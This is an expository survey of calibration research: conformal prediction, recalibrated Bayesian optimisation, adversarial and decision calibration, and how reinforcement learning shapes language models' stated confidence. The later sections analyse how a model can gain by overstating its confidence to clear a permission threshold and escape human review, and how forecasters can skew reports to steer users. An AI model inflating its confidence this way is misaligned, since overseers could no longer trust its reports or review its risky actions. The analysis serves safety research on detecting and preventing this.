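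The guarantee is weak until many rounds have passed. Starting from α(1) = 0.1, the bound on the gap between the error rate and its target is 181/T, so after 1,000 rounds the error rate could still be as high as 28%. Guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,000 rounds. The method did much better than this on data from the stock market and from election night in 2020, where its coverage stayed close to 90%. Sets with a fixed α(t) lost coverage for some stocks, and whenever the election results moved into a new time zone. The shifts in these data were not caused by a search for high predictions.

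The method also needs every outcome promptly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles late outcomes by splitting the rounds into several interleaved sequences and updating each separately. The sequences' bounds add up, so using ten sequences makes the overall bound about ten times as wide.

Useless sets can also satisfy the guarantee, which is a more basic weakness. A forecaster who endlessly repeats a cycle of nine infinite sets and one empty set has exactly 90% coverage without looking at the data. The method behaves similarly when the step size is large. With γ = 1, a miss at α(t) = 0.1 lowers that value to −0.8, and the next nine sets are infinite. Yet the bound is 1.9/T, about 95 times tighter than before. Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps can make the sets swing between too cautious and too narrow.

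*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that strict coverage guarantees can force a forecaster to disagree more with an oracle, an ideal method that knows more than the forecaster. If the gap between actual and target coverage must shrink as fast as 1/T^β on every sequence, the smallest achievable disagreement grows in proportion to T^max(1/2, β). Guarantees up to β = 1/2 therefore don't make the disagreement grow faster, but stricter ones do. The bound above, with its fixed step size, has β = 1.

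*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. In a search, the misses could all be among the designs with the highest predictions.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a stronger method that gives correct coverage separately for each threshold used to form the sets, which rules out the trick with infinite and empty sets. It also gives correct coverage within any groups of inputs the user specifies, such as proteins with more than five mutations. Both guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the data. Rare groups still need many rounds before their observed coverage is informative.

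### Recalibration in Bayesian optimisation

Overconfidence can stop Bayesian optimisation from exploring, as when the chooser never tried B. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021) therefore recalibrate the model in every round. To do this without extra measurements, they leave out each measured point in turn, predict it from the others, and check how often the outcomes fall within the stated ranges. They then use a second model to widen or narrow the stated standard deviations before choosing the next point.

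In one run on the Forrester function, a standard test problem with a single input, the three starting points missed the region with the lowest value. The ordinary model was overconfident, so the search did not explore that region and stayed at a poor solution. Recalibration widened the model's uncertainty ranges, which had been too narrow, and the search found the minimum. The table gives average results over five runs on three test functions, where lower values are better.

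| Function | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester (1 input) | −0.99 | −4.98 |
| Ackley (2 inputs) | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Alpine (10 inputs) | 15.5 | 12.5 |

Five runs is a small sample. On Forrester, a simple transformation of the outcomes did better than recalibration, reaching −6.02. On seven further functions, Deshpande and Kuleshov report that recalibration improved results on four, tied on two and did worse on one. Their theory also assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't show that predictions are right at the points a search picks.

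In *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, with 1,000 searches for each type of model. They measured calibration error as the average squared gap between stated and actual frequencies on randomly chosen inputs, and final shortfall as the difference between the best value found and the true minimum.

| Model | Calibration error, random training data | Calibration error, data from search | The same after recalibration | Final shortfall | Final shortfall with recalibration |
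|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.0316 | 0.0396 |

Models trained on data from a search were several times worse calibrated than models trained on the same amount of random data. Recalibration corrected part of this but did not generally improve the search. Foldager and colleagues suggest this is because recalibration is unreliable with so few measurements. Better-calibrated types of model tended to find better solutions, but among searches with the same type of model, that relationship disappeared or, for one poor type, reversed.

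The number of starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Foldager and colleagues began each search with ten random points. When Deshpande and Kuleshov varied the number on the Forrester function, recalibration sped up the search with three starting points but not with ten. Recalibration therefore seems most useful when a model has little data and is overconfident about a region it hasn't explored. The larger study is better evidence about the typical case, where recalibration helps little or not at all.

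### Calibration against an adversary

A forecaster who announces a single probability can't stay calibrated if the outcome reacts to it. Suppose an opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, as in the hospital with no stable forecast. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can still be calibrated in the long run against any opponent who must choose the weather before seeing the random draw.

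A simpler proof that Foster published a year later shows how. The forecaster uses only a grid of probabilities, such as the whole percentages from 0% to 100%, and records how often it rained after each one. If some forecast has an accurate record, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high, and the forecaster picks between them at random, with probabilities that balance their past errors. Whether it rains or stays dry, the result then worsens one record about as much as it improves the other.

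This kind of calibration takes a lot of data. With the classic methods, the error falls with the number of rounds T roughly as 1/T^(1/3), so reducing it to 0.01 takes on the order of a million rounds. Estimating a single frequency that precisely takes about 10,000.

*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) extends the approach to numerical outcomes and tests it in Bayesian optimisation, where the search itself shifts the data. On a ten-input version of the Ackley function, the average minimum found fell from 14.6 to 10.9, again over only five runs.

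### Forecasts that are unbiased for each decision

Full calibration becomes impractical when a forecast covers many quantities at once. A forecast of ten option values, each rounded to one of 11 levels, can take about 26 billion forms, and full calibration would require an accurate record for every form. Decision calibration, which Zhao and co-authors proposed in 2021, requires only that forecasts be right on average over the cases in which they lead to the same decision. With ten possible decisions and ten option values, there are 100 averages to check.

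Noarov, Roth and co-authors showed in 2023 how to produce such forecasts round by round, even against an adversary. The forecaster lists the relevant events in advance, such as "the forecast leads this person to choose option 3", and keeps the forecasts nearly unbiased within each event. The bound on the bias within an event is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds in which the event happens, and it grows slowly with the number of events listed. For ten options, ten events and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 0.12 for an event that happened 1,000 times. For an event that happened ten times, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing if values lie between 0 and 1.

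The guarantee protects people who choose the best option according to the forecast and whose decisions are on the list. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 40% of the days in each half. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 10% carries it every day, and the forecasts are right on average over those days. An organiser who cancels an outdoor concert when the forecast is at least 50% would cancel on half of all days, even though the chance of rain on those days is only 40%. To protect the organiser, the forecaster must add that decision to the list.

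The method of Noarov, Roth and co-authors also assumes that the forecaster learns the outcome of every option after each round. This holds for an investor, who can look up the returns of shares he didn't buy, but not for a laboratory, which learns nothing about proteins it didn't make. The laboratory can still check whether its forecasts are unbiased for the options it selects, and if they are, they are free of the overstatement that the optimizer's curse causes. In the example with A and B, the estimates eventually pass this check almost perfectly, because the chooser's estimate of A becomes accurate and the chooser never selects B. The chooser still loses 1 in every round, and could discover this only by trying B.

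## Language models trained on their own stated confidence

A language model can state how confident it is in an answer, for example by giving a date and adding that it is 80% sure. Further training can change both the answers and the stated confidence. The stated confidence can become unreliable even without an attacker, because its accuracy depends on what the training rewards.

### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

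Developers often use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. A model asked for a stranger's birthday therefore has a higher expected reward if it guesses, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

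Most benchmarks create the same incentive. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses, gets a quarter of them right, and scores 70. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

This reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence, so training doesn't reward expressing doubt. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, instead uses a proper loss, which depends directly on the model's probabilities.

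Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 9 points for t = 0.9 and 3 points for t = 0.75, although the paper gives the second as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above a confidence of 67%. This scoring makes abstaining the better choice when the model's confidence is below t, but it doesn't reward the model for stating an accurate probability.

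### Measured calibration after training

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose plots Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D were well calibrated, but they became less so after reinforcement learning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one model with 7 billion parameters. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on preferences between answers and was significantly miscalibrated. Only the first two had learned from proper losses, which fits the explanation that calibration comes from the loss.

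Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how a reward based only on correctness affects stated confidence. They trained another model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. After training, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions.

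The fall in calibration error can be explained by the rise in accuracy, from 40% to 63%, without the model having learned to express doubt. A model that claims certainty about every answer and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of 0.37. The trained model's stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The rise in error on the other questions is less certain, because it depends on how the confidence is elicited. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, the error was 0.39, about the same as before training.

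More recent work also finds stated confidence unreliable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers damage calibration because they optimise accuracy and rarely measure anything else. It cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and co-authors that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) asked ten open-weight models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The average correlation between these estimates and the models' actual accuracy was 0.04. The test didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The models were also small, so the largest current models may do better.

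### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' remedy, called RLCR, makes the reward depend on the stated confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts it from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)².

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

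p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals the true probability p, because its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive below p and negative above it. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected reward of 0.49, while reporting 100% gives 0.40. In general, a report that is off by d lowers the expected reward by d².

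If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It still gains nothing by refusing to answer, but it now has a reason to report low confidence when it is guessing.

The reward must include both correctness and calibration. If developers rewarded only calibration, an honest 70% answer would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Even with both parts, replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty would make the deliberately wrong answer score higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper penalty avoids this problem if the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

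For the HotpotQA experiment, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training and with a second model trained to judge the first one's answers.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unseen tasks | Calibration error, six unseen tasks |
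|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 on the trained tasks and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unseen ones. The improvement is large compared with ordinary training but small compared with a separate judge, and on the trained mathematics tasks RLCR did no better than the judge. RLCR's practical advantage is that it needs only one model.

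The change in the reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.09. But on unseen tasks the error was 0.21, which means that stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. On some of these tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also added up to more than 100%.

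### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

Yax and colleagues' main experiment suggests a reason why calibration carries over so poorly. They trained the same ten models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the correct option. The prediction came from a simple readout of each model's internal values rather than a statement in words, and the training used known targets instead of reinforcement learning. On test questions from topics not used in training, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73.

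They then asked whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency, which is how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 on their scale from 0 to 1, whichever option it favours. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

| Test questions (one 9-billion-parameter model) | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
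|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialties. On the medical questions, the model strongly overestimated its accuracy when it consistently chose the same wrong option. The same pattern held on average across the ten models. When models were trained on arithmetic, their stated confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions differed more from the training data.

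Consistency is still useful because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right. But it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, just as agreement in an ensemble can't reveal an error all its members share. Yax and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so longer reasoning might reveal some of these mistakes. Their result nevertheless fits RLCR's low error on trained tasks and much higher error on unseen ones.

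### Confidence as the reward

A developer without correct answers might reward a model for being confident. If stated confidence is the whole reward, the model maximises its reward by reporting 100% for every answer. Rewarding confidence alongside the Brier score also distorts the reports. Suppose the reward is −(q − c)² + wq, where q is the stated confidence, c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model reports p + w/2, up to a maximum of 1. With w = 0.2, the model reports 10 percentage points too high when p is at most 90%, and 100% when p is higher.

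Rewarding a model for its stated confidence can make its accuracy collapse, as Rentschler and Roberts found when a model evaluated its own solutions. Yax and colleagues' findings offer a possible explanation. If confidence mostly reflects consistency, rewarding it strengthens the answers that a model already favours. This helps while those answers are usually right, but it also strengthens the model's consistent mistakes, because consistent answers earn the reward whether or not they are correct.

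Developers can also use confidence to select answers without training on it. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from the RLCR model and kept the one with the highest stated confidence. Accuracy improved with the number of samples, but a majority vote weighted by confidence was more accurate. The optimizer's curse may partly explain the difference, because the most confident answer is likely to be one whose confidence is too high, and a vote relies less on any single confidence report.

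### When the report decides whether the model may act

RLCR makes honest reports optimal because the stated confidence affects only the Brier score. In practice, someone may also use it to decide what the model is allowed to do. For example, a coding assistant might be allowed to change a program without human review only if it reports at least 90% confidence that the change is correct. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that is rewarded for calibration and also benefits from acting without human approval.

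Suppose the change has a 70% chance of being correct, the model must report at least 90% to get permission, and the Brier score has a weight of 1. Reporting 90% instead of 70% increases the expected penalty by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. If permission is worth more than 0.04 to the model, it does better by overstating its confidence. It has no reason to report more than 90%, since that would only increase the penalty.

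If the benefit is B, the model overstates its confidence on every task whose true probability is between 0.9 − √B and 0.9. The table assumes that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Benefit of permission | Lowest true probability that gets permission | Success rate of tasks overstated as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.04 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 65% |

A larger weight on the Brier score removes the incentive for large overstatements, but some incentive for small ones always remains. A task just below the limit needs only a tiny overstatement, which the score barely penalises. With a weight of 10 and a benefit of 0.04, the model would still overstate its confidence on tasks with a true probability above about 84%.

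The trilemma in the title is that a model can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success, and get permission. If the most useful action has a 70% chance of success and permission requires 90%, the model can do only two of the three. It can report 70% and wait for approval, report 90% and act, or choose a smaller change that really does have a 90% chance of success.

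The theorem requires that some tasks fall below the limit and that only reporting the true probability maximises the calibration score. Calibration here means that the reported probability is correct for every task. Under Dawid's weaker definition, the conflict can disappear. Suppose half the tasks have a 99% chance of success and the other half 85%. A model that reports 92% every time is calibrated on average and always gets permission, but its reports don't show which tasks are risky, and an ordinary calibration check would not catch this.

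An overseer can detect overstatement by comparing reports with results, but detecting small overstatements takes a lot of data. About 150 tasks of the same kind are enough to detect an overstatement of 20 percentage points with error rates of 5%, according to a formula in the paper's proof, while an overstatement of 2 points takes about 15,000 tasks.

The model doesn't have to plan any of this. If training tries different reports and reinforces those that get more reward, it will reinforce the ones that happen to clear the limit. Lovén and colleagues prove a version of this for one class of training methods. They also tested 540 configurations by picking the best-scoring of several responses, and report that the results confirmed all five of their predictions. This experiment is good evidence about what selection favours, but weaker evidence about what a model would learn from training.

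### What would restore honest reports

If the overseer gives permission regardless of the report, the incentive to report honestly stays intact, but the report no longer provides a safety check. The overseer can instead accept some overstatement and raise the limit to allow for it. Suppose the overseer wants to approve tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, and the benefit of permission is 0.04. A limit of 90% then lets exactly those tasks through, even though many of the reports are inflated.

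This works only if the benefit is the same for every task and the overseer knows what it is. The desired standard also has to be far enough below 100% to leave room for a higher limit. If the overseer wants a true probability of at least 90%, the limit would have to be 110%, and even requiring a report of 100% would let through tasks with a true probability of 80%.

Lovén and colleagues describe two ways to get honest reports. The first is to have a separate critic report the confidence. Developers train the critic only on the Brier score, so its reward doesn't depend on whether the acting model gets permission. The proof assumes that the critic has the same access to the true probability of success as the acting model. Small errors in the critic's estimates hardly affect its calibration score, but they let through some tasks just below the limit. An acting model trained to get permission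 may also learn to produce work that a learned critic overrates, a problem common to all proxies.

The second solution is an enforced commitment. The overseer fixes the rules in advance, blocks departures from them, and sends every task below the limit to a competent person or a stronger system. The work still gets done, but the model has less autonomy. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the reward alone would not make the model follow these rules. The solution therefore requires a way to enforce honest reports, but they don't explain how to build one.

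The conflict between scoring a forecast and acting on it is older than language models. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Chen and co-authors that a decision-maker can restore honest forecasts by sometimes choosing at random among all the options and adjusting the scores for the probability of each choice. This works only if the decision-maker controls everything the forecaster gains from the decision, so it fails when a model benefits from the action itself.

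### A forecaster with an error allowance

In the trilemma, every overstatement is penalised. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) instead studies a forecaster who is allowed up to a set average calibration error without penalty. The forecaster cares about what the user does with the forecasts, and the user takes them at face value.

Suppose half of all cases are strong, with a 95% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 45% chance. The user acts whenever the forecast is at least 90%, and the forecaster wants the user to act as often as possible. If the forecasts are honest, the user acts in 50% of cases. The forecaster can raise this to about 56% without any calibration error by forecasting 90% for all the strong cases and one in nine of the weak ones, because 90% of the cases in that group then succeed. If an average error of 5 percentage points is allowed, the forecaster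 can include one in three of the weak cases, and the user acts 67% of the time. The remaining weak cases still get an accurate forecast of 45%.

All of the error therefore falls on the forecasts that lead to action, where only 82.5% of cases succeed instead of 90%. Feng and Tang prove a more general pattern for forecasters whose benefit depends only on the forecast. When the limit applies to the average absolute error, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones, and report those in the middle accurately, although sometimes it distorts only one of these ranges, or neither.

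They note that neural networks often show a similar pattern and suggest that their model explains it, with the training loss in the role of the forecaster's interests. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because a network can become overconfident in other ways, such as when its reward doesn't depend on its confidence. The explanation also depends on users trusting the forecasts. A user who kept a record of the 90% forecasts would eventually notice the lower success rate and could stop acting on them.
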